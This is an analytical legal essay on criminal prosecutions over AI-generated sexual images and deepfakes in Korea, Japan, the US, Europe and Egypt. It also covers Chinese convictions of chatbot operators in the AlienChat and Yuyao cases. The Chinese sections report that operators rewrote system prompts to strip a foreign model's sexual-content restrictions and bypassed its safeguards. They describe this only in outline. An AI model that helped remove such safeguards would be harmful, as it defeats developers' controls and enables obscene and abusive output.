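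Using a real minor's photograph in a fake image does not always make a conviction easier. In South Korea, a man in his twenties paid 20,000 won (about $13) for composites that put the faces of underage celebrities on nude photographs of other women. A court in Cheonan acquitted him in 2026 of possessing child exploitation material. The judges found that no child appeared in the pictures, which were crude enough to be obvious fakes. They also found that being in a pop group did not make it common knowledge that the singers were under 19, according to Herald Business.

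Together, the Busan and Cheonan cases have the odd result that a convincing picture of a child who never existed is illegal, while a poor fake of an actual teenager may not be, even though only the second has a victim who can recognise herself. This happens because the Korean definition depends on what a viewer would see. The Cheonan decision comes from a trial court, and the judges said only that the statute in the indictment didn't fit, which leaves open a charge under laws on sexual deepfakes.

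Japan's child pornography law protects actual children, so it does not cover images of wholly invented children, but the Supreme Court held in 2020 that computer graphics of a real child can qualify. OECD's *Japanese Teacher Sentenced for Possessing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images* (2026) reports that a former primary school teacher in Nagoya was sentenced to three and a half years over AI-made images of his female pupils, the first time Japan had applied the law to AI images. Simple possession carries at most one year, so the sentence must also reflect more serious charges.

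### The customers in Operation Cumberland

Most of these defendants made images themselves, but Operation Cumberland also targeted buyers. Danish police led the operation with support from Europol, the EU's police agency. The main suspect, a Danish man, allegedly ran an online platform for AI-generated CSAM. Customers around the world paid for a password that unlocked the material, according to *Operation Cumberland* (Syracuse Journal of International Law and Commerce, 2025).

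Danish police arrested him in November 2024. When a platform charges its users, investigators may be able to identify them through bank or card payments. Paying also makes it hard for a customer to claim that he came across the images by accident. The police have not said publicly how they traced individual buyers.

On 26 February 2025, police in 19 countries carried out a joint operation against generated child abuse images. Europol counted 273 suspects, 25 arrests, 33 house searches and 173 seized electronic devices, according to Good Morning America's *EU launches global sting operation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. Europol expected more arrests, and for some of the other suspects it planned warning letters, social media messages and visits from officers.

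Europol said the lack of national laws on such material made the investigation "exceptionally challenging", according to BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse*. The EU's private-use exemption covers only people who make the images themselves, so it would not have protected the buyers. A country's reservation to the Lanzarote Convention could have protected them, because it can exempt possession of images of children who don't exist.

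The outcomes are mostly unknown. Australian police charged a 31-year-old from Queensland and a 38-year-old from New South Wales, and both received bail (Australian Federal Police, *Operation Cumberland*, 2025). In Bosnia and Herzegovina, police acting on information from Europol arrested a man in Banja Luka and prepared a criminal report for prosecutors, according to the Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others*. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a verdict against the main suspect or either Australian.

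### Does a ban on virtual images punish thought?

The Cumberland suspects traded their images, but Charlebois was sentenced for images on his phone and the Busan defendant for images he had shown to nobody. Critics of such convictions argue that a person who invents the child, keeps the picture at home and never approaches anyone is punished only for his fantasies. American courts accept a version of this argument for possession at home.

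In *Sharpe*, the Supreme Court of Canada protected private drawings and writings, reasoning that banning them would intrude deeply on personal expression while doing little to protect children. The Court has not decided whether a generated image qualifies for the same protection. A defendant could argue that he alone chose what to depict. Prosecutors could answer that the software made the picture from other people's photographs, so he did not create it alone, and that a lifelike image is more dangerous than a sketch if it circulates.

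Supporters of a full ban reply that virtual images still harm real children. The Council of Europe's *AI-generated child sexual exploitation and sexual abuse material* (2026) makes three arguments that prosecutors also made against Anderegg, about grooming, the normalising of abuse and the difficulty of finding real victims. In 2024, the Council of Europe said that people who make deepfakes pose as much risk to children as those who possess images of real abuse. Riehle's *Hit against AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) adds that even fully artificial images contribute to the sexualisation of children.

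The use of such images in grooming is a good reason to punish people who show them to children, but a weaker reason to punish people who show them to no one. The Busan court also relied on the claim that the images normalise abuse, saying that they distort attitudes to sex and can lead to further crimes, though the Seventh Circuit found the research on that claim inconclusive.

Prosecutors in Scotland argued in Bergman's case that every AI-generated image involves real victims because the apps draw on pictures of actual abuse. That is true of a model trained on such pictures, but the presence of abuse images in one major training dataset doesn't show that every app depends on them. A court that relied on this argument would need evidence about the particular model.

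The argument that generated images make real victims harder to identify is the strongest one for a ban because it doesn't depend on what a viewer may do later. Police may also dismiss a real victim as artificial, and private collections cause the same problem once officers seize them. But the argument justifies banning only images that could pass for photographs, and English law also bans some that nobody would mistake for photographs.

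## Who is prosecuted for sexual deepfakes of real people?

A real person shown in a sexual deepfake can recognise herself, report it and give evidence, so the dispute over invented children doesn't arise. The defendants in the best-known cases are users of AI tools, and many of them knew their victims. James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, harassed women he had dated. In April 2026 he became the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, the 2025 US law against publishing intimate images without consent.

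Between December 2024 and June 2025, Strahler sent threats and nude images, both real and AI-generated, to at least six women. He sent fakes of one woman to her co-workers, and told the women's mothers that he would send out more unless they sent him nude pictures of themselves. He also used the faces of boys from his area to make child sexual abuse material. His phone held more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models, according to the US Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse, and investigators flagged another 2,400 images and videos on the phone.

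The first woman went to the police in January 2025, and Strahler admitted sending the material. Ohio had no sextortion law at the time, so police could charge him only with misdemeanours, a detective told A&E Crime + Investigation's *An Ohio Man Was the First to Be Convicted*. He was soon free and kept harassing her despite her protective order. After two more women called the police in June, local officers brought in federal investigators.

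On 7 April 2026 Strahler pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene visual representations of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries (the Take It Down Act offence). On 8 September a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1448*, 2026). The US Attorney, Dominick Gerace, told WHIO-TV that the sentence should warn others that "significant prison time will result". Prosecutors charged none of the companies whose tools he used.

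### How much of the sentence came from the Act?

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" online. A digital forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered by AI or other technical means, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a genuine one. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that:

- she did not consent to publication;
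- she had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting;
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern;
- the defendant intended to cause harm, or did cause it.

If the victim is under 18, prosecutors must instead prove that the defendant meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse someone sexually.

The maximum sentence for publishing a forgery is two years in prison if it depicts an adult and three if it depicts a minor. Threatening to publish one carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if the victim is a minor. The Act sets the same maximums for publishing genuine images.

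Strahler's publication count probably concerned adult women, and so carried at most two years, because the Act excludes images that count as child pornography or fall under section 1466A, the obscenity statute that prosecutors also used against Steven Anderegg. Cyberstalking normally carries up to five years under the US Code, and producing material under section 1466A carries five to 20.

If he pleaded guilty to one count of each, the Take It Down Act and cyberstalking counts could account for at most seven of the 15 years. The child-obscenity count must then account for at least eight, and could account for all 15. The Take It Down Act therefore added at most two years, and none if the judge ordered the terms to run at the same time. No published source appears to give the breakdown.

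Sentences in two similar cases support this calculation. Jack Erselius, a 20-year-old from Iowa, was sentenced in July 2026 to 15 years for receiving child pornography and 11 counts of cyberstalking, after creating AI images of 13 real minors (US Department of Justice (2026)). In Strahler's own federal district, Austin Pittman was sentenced to 14 years for two child pornography crimes, according to the US Department of Justice's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison*. He altered pictures of real children with AI and distributed other CSAM that did not involve AI. Neither announcement names an offence under the Take It Down Act.

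The Act also covered only a small part of what Strahler did, because the US Constitution forbids punishing conduct that was not a crime when it happened. President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025 and police arrested Strahler on 12 June, so he could be prosecuted under it only for forgeries he published in those three and a half weeks.

The Act matters more when the victims are adults and the defendant has made no threats. Cyberstalking requires a course of conduct, so without the Act, someone who posts a single forgery of a former partner might not have committed a federal crime. State law may not cover it either. Every state has some protection against publishing intimate images without consent, but many of these laws omit images made with software, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, published by the National Association of Attorneys General.

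### Schoolchildren as defendants

Many of the people who make these images are children. Matthew Faranda-Diedrich, a lawyer who handles deepfake cases, says that in most of his cases both the victims and the perpetrators were 14 to 16 years old (Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026)). The programs they use, often called "nudify" apps, cost very little and need only a photograph of the person clothed.

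The first such case to attract worldwide attention was in Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain. In September 2023, more than 20 girls, the youngest aged 11, learned that AI-generated nude pictures of them were circulating in WhatsApp groups. Schoolmates had made the pictures by running photographs from the girls' social media accounts through an app.

In 2024 a juvenile court in Badajoz convicted 15 minors of 20 counts of creating child abuse images and 20 counts of violating the victims' moral integrity, a Spanish offence of degrading treatment. It placed each on probation for a year and ordered them to attend classes on equality and the responsible use of technology.

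Neither offence mentions AI. Spain's child pornography law includes realistic images of minors, which made the case fairly easy to charge. If the girls had been adults, prosecutors would have had to rely on the moral integrity offence or on laws protecting privacy and honour.

The mild outcome follows from Spain's law on juvenile offenders, which applies to children aged 14 to 17 and requires judges to give special weight to the child's age, family circumstances and interests, not only to the seriousness of the act. Children under 14 have no criminal responsibility, so the authorities could only refer the youngest suspects to child protection services. In 2025 Spain's data protection agency separately imposed a regulatory fine of €2,000 on one person for spreading the images, and reduced it to €1,200 for prompt payment and an admission of responsibility.

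Two boys at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, made about 350 fake nude images and videos of some 60 girls, most of them fellow pupils. Both boys were 14 at the time. In December 2024 prosecutors charged each with 59 counts of sexual abuse of children, the state's name for its child sexual abuse material (CSAM) offences, along with conspiracy and other offences. An adult convicted on that many counts could face decades in prison.

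The boys admitted the main charges in juvenile court. In March 2026, after many of the girls had described their distress, the judge put both boys on probation and ordered 60 hours of community service, restitution and no contact with the victims. If they stay out of trouble, the court can clear their records after two years. The judge reportedly said that adults would probably have gone to prison, and that he had heard neither boy apologise.

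Pennsylvania's Juvenile Act explains much of the gap. It requires courts to balance protecting the community, holding the child accountable to victims and helping the child become a responsible adult. Some of the girls will still feel that two years of good behaviour is a light penalty for images that may circulate for the rest of their lives. The argument for leniency is that a 14-year-old may not grasp the harm, and that a permanent record as a sex offender could ruin a life without helping the victims. Both courts also had reason to include some supervision or education, since the defendants would go on living near the girls.

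The school in Lancaster received an anonymous tip in November 2023 but did not tell the police, who began investigating only after further reports in mid-2024. Prosecutors charged no school officials because they concluded that the state's reporting law did not require the officials to act. Faranda-Diedrich argues that schools should treat these images as CSAM and call the police immediately.

### South Korea's Telegram cases

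South Korea has prosecuted sexual deepfakes on a larger scale than most countries, and most of the suspects are schoolchildren. In August 2024 Korean journalists reported on a network of chat rooms on the messaging app Telegram, many organised by school or university. Members shared photographs of women and girls they knew, and bots turned the photographs into sexual images. One channel had about 220,000 members.

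Korean police recorded 156 cases of sexual deepfakes in 2021, 160 in 2022, 180 in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024. Some of the increase in 2024 must reflect victims coming forward after the publicity, and police also devoted more officers to the problem. They apprehended 682 suspects that year. Of these, 548 (80 per cent) were teenagers, and 104 were aged 10 to 13. Korean courts can order protective measures for children of that age, such as supervision or counselling, but can't impose a criminal punishment.

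The longest sentences went to adults. In October 2024 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced a 40-year-old graduate of Seoul National University, surnamed Park, to ten years in prison, and a fellow graduate, surnamed Kang, to four. They had made or spread sexual deepfakes of dozens of women, including some from the university. An appeal court later reduced Park's sentence to nine years and Kang's to three and a half.

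In November 2025 the same district court gave a life sentence at first instance to Kim Nok-wan, who led a Telegram group that had abused more than 200 people. The group blackmailed many of its victims, sometimes with deepfakes. Kim was also guilty of raping minors, so his sentence is weak evidence of the usual punishment for making a deepfake.

Before the scandal, Korean law punished making a sexual deepfake only if the maker intended to distribute it, so a suspect could claim that he had made the images for himself. Viewing them was not punished. The National Assembly amended the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes on 26 September 2024, and the changes took effect on 16 October.

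South Korea's amended law no longer requires an intention to distribute, and the maximum sentence for making or spreading a deepfake rose from five years to seven. Buying, possessing, storing or viewing one now carries up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000). Distributing deepfakes online for profit carries at least three years in prison.

Legislators considered punishing only people who "knowingly" possessed or watched the material, but removed the word before the final vote because they feared suspects would plead ignorance. Removing it had a limited effect because Korea's general criminal code still requires intent. Prosecutors must show that a viewer at least accepted that he might be watching a sexual deepfake, and someone who opened an unlabelled file by accident should have a defence.

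The Korean offence is much broader than the American one, which does not cover making, keeping or watching a sexual deepfake of an adult. Korean police can act against viewers as well as makers, which matters in chat rooms where thousands of members only watch. The law also criminalises many teenagers who did not make any deepfakes. Recorded cases kept rising after the amendment, which may reflect the new offences and more reporting as well as more crime.

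### Prosecutions in Europe and Egypt

European countries have been adding offences, though the heaviest sentences again tend to involve other crimes. In England, Brandon Tyler, a 26-year-old from Essex, posted deepfakes of 20 women he knew on a forum that glorified rape, sometimes with their names and contact details. He admitted harassment as well as sharing intimate images, and in April 2025 a judge at Chelmsford Crown Court sentenced him to five years in prison. Sharing an intimate image with intent to cause distress carries at most two years, so the harassment explains much of the sentence, as the other counts do in Strahler's case.

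English law has since moved closer to Korea's. Since February 2026 it has been an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to make one, even if nobody shares it. In France, publishing a sexual deepfake without consent has been punishable since 2024 by up to two years in prison, or three if it is published online. Prosecutors in Paris are investigating sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok.

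A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires most member countries to criminalise the publishing of sexual deepfakes by 14 June 2027. The offence must cover anyone who makes or alters sexual images of a person without consent and then makes them accessible to the public, if this is likely to cause serious harm. The maximum sentence must be at least one year in prison. The directive doesn't require countries to punish making or possessing a deepfake that stays private, so someone in Spain or Germany who makes one of an adult and keeps it to themselves may still commit no crime under that country's deepfake law after the deadline.

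An Egyptian case shows that a court can convict without a specific deepfake offence. In 2026 a court in Damanhour gave a student a suspended one-year prison sentence for blackmailing a relative with fake AI-generated content, according to the OECD's *Court Sentences Student for AI-Based Blackmail, Calls for Urgent Regulation*. The threat was criminal whether the pictures were real, drawn or generated. Egypt's 2018 cybercrime law also punishes using software to link someone's personal data to indecent content, which covers much of the same conduct without mentioning AI.

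The judges still asked for urgent legislation on the misuse of AI. Their verdict suggests that a new law would make less difference in blackmail cases than in cases where someone publishes a fake and demands nothing.

### Proving consent, identity and authorship

Lack of consent is usually the easiest of these elements to prove, because few people agree to the publication of a sexual deepfake of themselves and the victim can testify that they did not. The Take It Down Act rules out two likely defences by providing that neither agreeing to the creation of an intimate image nor sending it to someone counts as consent to its publication. If the victim is a minor, prosecutors do not have to prove lack of consent.

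It is harder to establish that the victim is identifiable. Under the Act, the image must display the victim's face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark. A generated body with a real woman's face clearly qualifies, but a figure that only resembles her might not, and a defendant could argue that the model had generated an image of someone else.

The forgery must also look real. A defendant could argue that a clumsy fake, or one with a prominent AI label, is not "indistinguishable" from a genuine picture, although it may humiliate the victim just as much. Italy's 2025 offence is similarly limited, covering only AI-made or altered content that could mislead people about whether it is genuine. Korea's deepfake law instead applies to material that could cause sexual desire or shame, so it might cover the crude composites in the Cheonan case.

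The Act also doesn't define "publish," and the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that a court might not apply the word to an email or direct message sent to one person. If the word is ambiguous, judges may have to prefer the narrower meaning. This could matter a great deal in school cases, where people often send pictures privately from one phone to another. Strahler had sent fakes to several co-workers and posted others online, and he pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide the question.

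The main practical difficulty is often proving who made or posted the image. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, told Michigan Public that it is very hard to tell which service someone used without their devices or browser history. Strahler was easy to identify as a suspect because he harassed women who knew him. Police then found calls, messages and images on his phone, and he admitted sending them, according to Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law* (2026).

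Anonymous users are much harder to catch. In the Seoul National University case, several police stations had closed or suspended earlier complaints because they could not identify the senders. The journalist Won Eun-ji spent about two years undercover in the chat rooms and won Park's trust, which helped police find him. Telegram had long ignored Korean requests for user data. Seoul police opened a preliminary inquiry in 2024 into whether the company had abetted the crimes, and Telegram provided data that helped them catch Kim Nok-wan.

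When investigators can't find or reach the people behind a website, they can still take it offline. In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized domains that published forged nude images of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In September Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced that his office had seized 12 more sites, which used the likenesses of 1,200 people (Cole, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, 2026). In October an international operation took down two sites over CSAM and intimate images published without consent (US Department of Justice, *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites*, 2026). Seizing a site doesn't convict its operators, and Koltai says they often hold the same name under several domain endings so they can bring a site back.

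### Does the US Act punish protected speech?

By July 2026, Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) was describing a "flurry of prosecutions" under the US Take It Down Act, some of which it said raised serious questions. Senator Cory Booker had held up the bill in 2024 over vague language and overbroad criminal penalties, then accepted modest changes, according to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog. The post criticizes Congress for passing a sweeping restriction on online speech with minimal debate.

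The constitutional objection to the Act is that it restricts speech based on its content. Courts usually uphold such a law only if it is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. After the Supreme Court's decision on lies about military medals, the government can't defend the Act just by arguing that deepfakes are false.

Supporters reply that the Constitution already allows Congress to restrict some harmful content. *Memorandum TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists obscenity, CSAM and speech integral to a crime. Each category covers only some sexual deepfakes. Strahler's threats were plainly part of a crime. But a nude picture is not necessarily obscene, the CSAM cases concern children, and posting one fake of an adult without threatening her may not be part of any other crime.

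State court decisions give the Act better support. The Congressional Research Service counts six states whose highest courts have upheld laws against publishing intimate images without consent, and most of those courts applied the strictest test. Like those laws, the Act requires a guilty state of mind and an identifiable victim, and exempts matters of public concern.

The comparison is imperfect because the state cases mostly concerned genuine images, where the harm is the exposure of something private. A deepfake exposes nothing real, but its victims suffer much the same humiliation, and if the fake is convincing they also have to persuade people that it is false. A court could reasonably find the interest in preventing this harm just as strong. The hardest cases would involve politicians. A sexual fake made as satire might be about a matter of public concern, but the Act's exception depends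 on whether "what is depicted" is such a matter, and a judge could read that phrase narrowly.

The Take It Down Act's requirement that platforms remove reported images within 48 hours is more vulnerable to a court challenge than its criminal offence. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a platform that leaves an unlawful image up, while a platform that removes a lawful one in good faith is protected from liability. That gives companies a reason to remove anything reported, and the Act gives the person who posted the image no right to contest its removal. But the platforms' duties are civil and in a separate section, so a court could strike them down and leave the criminal offence in force.

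## When did Chinese courts treat an AI service's operators as the makers of its output?

A Shanghai court convicted the two people who ran the chatbot app AlienChat of producing obscene materials for profit, and an appeal court upheld their prison sentences on 3 December 2026. Customers had millions of conversations, many sexually explicit, with the app's AI characters, but no customer appears to have faced charges. In sexual deepfake cases, by contrast, almost everyone convicted was a user, and prosecutors rarely charged the people who ran the services used to make the images.

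### A companion app built on a foreign model

AlienChat, an app that went on sale in June 2023, offered young people intimacy and emotional support. Users registered, picked a character and chatted with it, and some paid for membership. The operators promoted the app with a chart of the most popular characters and rewards for people who created new ones, according to the Yangtse Evening Post (2026). In April 2024 a complaint from users led to the operators' arrest, and the service closed. By then it had about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000).

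Newspapers usually call the two defendants developers and give them pseudonyms, most often Wang and Li. The defendants were operators who connected their app to a language model built by a foreign company and wrote the system prompt. The trial court found that they had repeatedly rewritten this prompt to remove the model's restrictions on sexual content.

In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court sentenced Wang to four years in prison and Li to eighteen months. Both appealed. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the case on 14 January 2026 but adjourned it because the judges wanted to settle how the technology worked before hearing closing arguments. An expert gave evidence at a second hearing on 21 May. The final judgment changed the offence to producing *and disseminating* obscene materials for profit and left both sentences unchanged.

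### Who made the obscene text?

Article 363 of China's Criminal Law punishes anyone who produces, copies, publishes, sells or disseminates obscene materials for profit. Obscene materials depict sexual acts in detail or blatantly promote pornography. Scientific works on the human body and literary and artistic works of artistic value are exempt. Someone who generates an explicit story for private reading commits no crime, because they neither profit from it nor disseminate it.

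If AlienChat's users had made the text, the prosecution had a problem, because nobody had committed the main crime and it was hard to see what crime the operators could have helped with. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, argued that the operators had supplied a tool and at most helped users. He questioned punishing the helpers when the users had not been charged, according to South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*. The trial court could answer this objection only by treating the operators as the makers of the text.

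The court relied partly on the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services, which the Chinese government issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. The measures make a provider responsible as a producer of online content. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer a service to the public in mainland China, including a company that built its app on someone else's model. Providers must not generate obscene content. If illegal content appears, they must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator.

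The court cited this producer responsibility and found that Wang and Li had played a decisive role in producing the obscene text, according to Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*. The finding about their role matters more because the measures, like the deep synthesis rules, can't create a crime. The measures also impose the same responsibility on every provider, including one whose filters occasionally fail. If that responsibility were enough for a conviction, any chatbot company could be guilty of producing whatever its model generated.

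The defence also denied any intent to produce pornography. Wang's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, said his client had edited the prompt to make the characters livelier and better at meeting users' emotional needs. The judges disagreed because the prompt expressly permitted sexual content. They also found that Wang and Li had changed it to make sexual conversations run more smoothly, not to improve the model's performance. The operators had a review system, but it checked only the characters' background descriptions, not the conversations between users and the model.

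Zhou pointed out that the app was running before the 2023 measures existed and said that a start-up needed time to adapt. According to *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026), the court answered that the defendants worked in the industry and knew about the new rules, but neither carried out a security assessment nor filed with the regulator. AlienChat kept operating for about eight months after the measures took effect, which is a long time to leave explicit output unfiltered. The prompt is much better evidence that the defendants meant to produce pornography than their failure to file, which shows little about intent.

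He argued that the prompt given to the foreign model might not have caused the problem, because the models available at the time tended to produce explicit replies anyway. The trial court found that the model would not have produced obscene text continuously without the repeated rewriting. Both could be true, because a model that sometimes gives explicit replies may do so far more often once an operator tells it to.

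The remaining defence was that the chats harmed nobody. Each took place between one user and a machine, the user often led the conversation towards sex, and nobody else saw it. The trial court accepted that the chats lacked the characteristics of dissemination but still found serious social harm, because the amount of obscene text, the number of members and the income were all far above the thresholds for criminal liability.

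That answer relies on scale and doesn't explain what the harm was. Cao quotes Xu Hao, a Beijing lawyer who supported the verdict, as saying that the chats might be private but the platform was public and could harm users, especially minors. Chinese law doesn't require an identifiable victim here, since the Criminal Law lists obscenity among offences against public order. People who think criminal law should punish only harm to others will find this unconvincing, but a Chinese court has to apply the statute.

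Zhou said that the authorities should have started with a warning or an order to fix the service. The 2023 measures allow such steps, and a regulator could have used them against an operator that was merely careless. But these steps are a less obvious response to an operator that removed the restrictions itself and charged for the result.

### What the sample of chats proves

AlienChat's users had more than four million chats, too many to read, so police examined 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users. They classified 3,618 of the chats (29 per cent) as obscene, and 141 of the 150 users (94 per cent) had at least one such chat.

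The second percentage is weaker evidence than the first, though it sounds more damning. Users in the sample had an average of 83 chats each. If only one chat in thirty had been obscene, at random, about 94 per cent of users with 83 chats would still have had at least one obscene chat. The figure makes it hard to argue that only a handful of customers had misused the app, but it doesn't show that most customers came for sex.

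The 29 per cent figure better reflects how people used the service. About seven in ten chats were not obscene, which fits Wang's account of a companion app, but an operator who looked at any sizeable number of chats could hardly have missed the obscene ones.

The 29 per cent rate in the sample doesn't establish that about 1.2 million of the app's four million chats were obscene. The sample included only paying users, who were about a fifth of those registered and may have been more interested in explicit conversations. One person's chats also tend to resemble each other, so a few very active users could shift the result considerably. The court didn't need an estimate for all the chats, however, because the obscene ones in the sample were probably enough to convict.

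Neither percentage shows what caused the obscene replies. A fair test would compare the same model's replies to the same user messages with and without the rewritten prompt. Zhou asked the appeal court for experiments to check whether the same prompts would necessarily lead to obscene content, but no report mentions the court carrying any out. It should be enough for a prosecutor to show that the prompt caused the obscene output and that the defendants expected it to, even if the prompt doesn't always produce such content.

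### From "producing" to "producing and disseminating"

The appeal court's reasons had not become public by 5 December 2026, and newspapers learned of the outcome from Zhou and a defendant's family. Little is public about the expert evidence either. According to 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026), Zhou said that the court had chosen the expert, who dealt mainly with technical questions such as whether the model had obvious defects. The convictions imply that the judges did not think a defect excused Wang and Li, but they do not show whether the judges found one.

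The authorities had disagreed about the offence from the start. According to The Beijing News (2026), police first investigated Wang for illegal use of information networks, then detained him for producing obscene materials. Prosecutors approved his arrest for producing and disseminating them and for illegal use of networks. Police dropped dissemination before passing the file on for prosecution. The prosecutors then charged only dissemination, and the trial court convicted him only of production.

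The appeal court's wording combines the two, and without the court's reasons it is unclear what Wang and Li disseminated. The judges may have thought that sending each reply to a paying customer counted as dissemination. Or they may have meant the app itself, since Cao reports that the trial court regarded the software as obscene material because of what it frequently generated. If so, offering the app to the public would count as dissemination even if every chat stayed private.

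The change had little effect on punishment. Article 363 sets the same sentences for producing and disseminating, and the name of the offence lists what the defendant did. Chinese appeal courts also cannot increase a sentence when only the defendant has appealed. The unchanged sentences therefore don't show whether the appeal judges thought the case more or less serious than the trial court had.

Adding dissemination may have mattered for the reasoning, though. The number of registered members is one of the thresholds for this crime, but it applies only to publishing, selling or disseminating obscene material. The trial court had cited AlienChat's membership while convicting the operators only of production. The new wording removes that inconsistency.

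### Substantial control in the Yuyao case

By the time the appeal ended, a court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, had explained more fully why an operator can be the maker of an AI service's output. The main defendant, surnamed Zheng, was an AI programmer who had worked for a large Chinese games company. In July 2024 he came across a foreign sex chatbot and decided to build a similar one. He recruited five people, including a former colleague and someone he had met online.

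Their service opened on a foreign platform in January 2025. It used a foreign company's language model for conversations, and the team bypassed the model's safeguards, partly by rewriting system prompts. Customers could also spend points on pictures to match the conversation, and an image model generated these on servers the team had rented. The team later added animated pictures and ran competitions for new sexual characters, with points as prizes, according to the prosecutors' account in 绥滨县人民检察院's *将AI虚拟恋人异化为批量制黄工具，6人被判刑* (2026).

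Police arrested all six in September 2025. By then the service had generated more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones, and taken $24,000 (about 170,000 yuan) from customers. On 16 June 2026 the court convicted all six of producing obscene materials for profit. It fined them and gave them prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. Nobody appealed, so the judgment is final.

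Like Wang and Li, the defendants said they had wanted to provide companionship and that the users were the real makers. According to Xinhua, Zhu Zhanglin, the judge in charge of the case, defined "producing" as expressing particular ideas or feelings in obscene material by conceiving, designing or arranging it. In the past that usually meant writing or drawing by hand. She argued the law had to adapt now that a machine could do the drawing.

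The court accepted that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions, but they could do so only within a technical framework the defendants had built. It held that the defendants therefore had "substantial control" over the model's output and that their conduct directly caused the obscene content. Prosecutors had argued much the same, pointing out that the team had designed the service around sexual material.

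The Yuyao reasoning answers Yan's objection better than the producer responsibility in the 2023 measures does. Under it, the operators make the material themselves, with the customer's request as the last step, rather than helping with someone else's crime. They meet the profit requirement because they charge for it. The customer may have helped make the same picture but has no profit motive and so commits no crime.

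Every operator controls the framework in which its users type. A company that runs a homework chatbot, for example, chooses the model, writes the system prompt and decides which buttons appear on the screen. If that control were enough, the company could count as the maker of anything a pupil persuaded the chatbot to write. Unlike an operator that leaves its safeguards in place and is outwitted by a user, the Yuyao defendants removed the safeguards and built features for sexual content. Judge Zhu stressed both facts and described the conduct as turning a general tool into one that specialised in obscene material.

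It is less clear how a court would treat an operator that changed nothing and ignored obvious signs of obscene output. The AlienChat trial court counted the lack of real content review against the defendants, but it also had the rewritten prompts as evidence. Chinese courts have not, in any reported judgment, convicted an AI operator of producing obscene materials for negligence or inaction alone.

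### Technical neutrality and the overseas server

Judge Zhu also said that "technical neutrality" was not a defense. This is the argument that the supplier of a tool with lawful uses should not be liable for what others do with it. Chinese courts had considered it in an earlier case about Kuaibo, a video player whose servers stored obscene videos that users shared. In 2016 a Beijing court convicted the company and its chief executive, Wang Xin, of disseminating obscene materials for profit and sentenced Wang to three and a half years in prison. The company knew about the videos and could have blocked them, but kept profiting from the traffic.

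The Yuyao defendants had a weaker claim to neutrality than Kuaibo. Kuaibo's software played any video, and other people had made the obscene ones. Zheng's team changed a general model to produce obscene material, then added a feature to illustrate it. Judge Zhu rejected the technical neutrality argument, but she also said that models with built-in filters were not criminal tools in themselves, which leaves the argument available to people who supply such models unaltered.

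The team's other defence was that the service was legal abroad and that they had kept it off Chinese platforms to avoid causing harm in China. Prosecutors answered with the team's own messages. When the defendants noticed that customers in mainland China were having trouble paying, they fixed the payment system instead of blocking those customers. Zheng had also consulted a lawyer and knew that the project was illegal, and the team had replaced a phone number registered in a real name with an anonymous one from Hong Kong. Another defendant, surnamed Jiang, left after his girlfriend saw the material on his phone and urged him to quit. He later returned, partly because he had heard that a service launched abroad carried no risk.

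### Why the judge discounted the number of images

The thresholds come from a 2004 interpretation by China's Supreme People's Court and Supreme People's Procuratorate, written when most obscene material online consisted of files that people had collected and uploaded. It sets minimum quantities for the crime. Five times the minimum makes the circumstances "serious", and twenty-five times makes them "especially serious". Meeting the threshold on any one measure is enough. The table compares the main thresholds with the published figures for AlienChat and Yuyao.

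| Measure | Crime (up to 3 years) | Serious (3 to 10 years) | Especially serious (10 years to life) | AlienChat | Yuyao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene pictures, articles or messages | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 3,618 chats in the sample | Over 9,000 still images in the sample |
| Registered members | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 | About 116,000 | Not published |
| Fees or other illegal income (yuan) | 10,000 | 50,000 | 250,000 | 3.63 million | About 170,000 |

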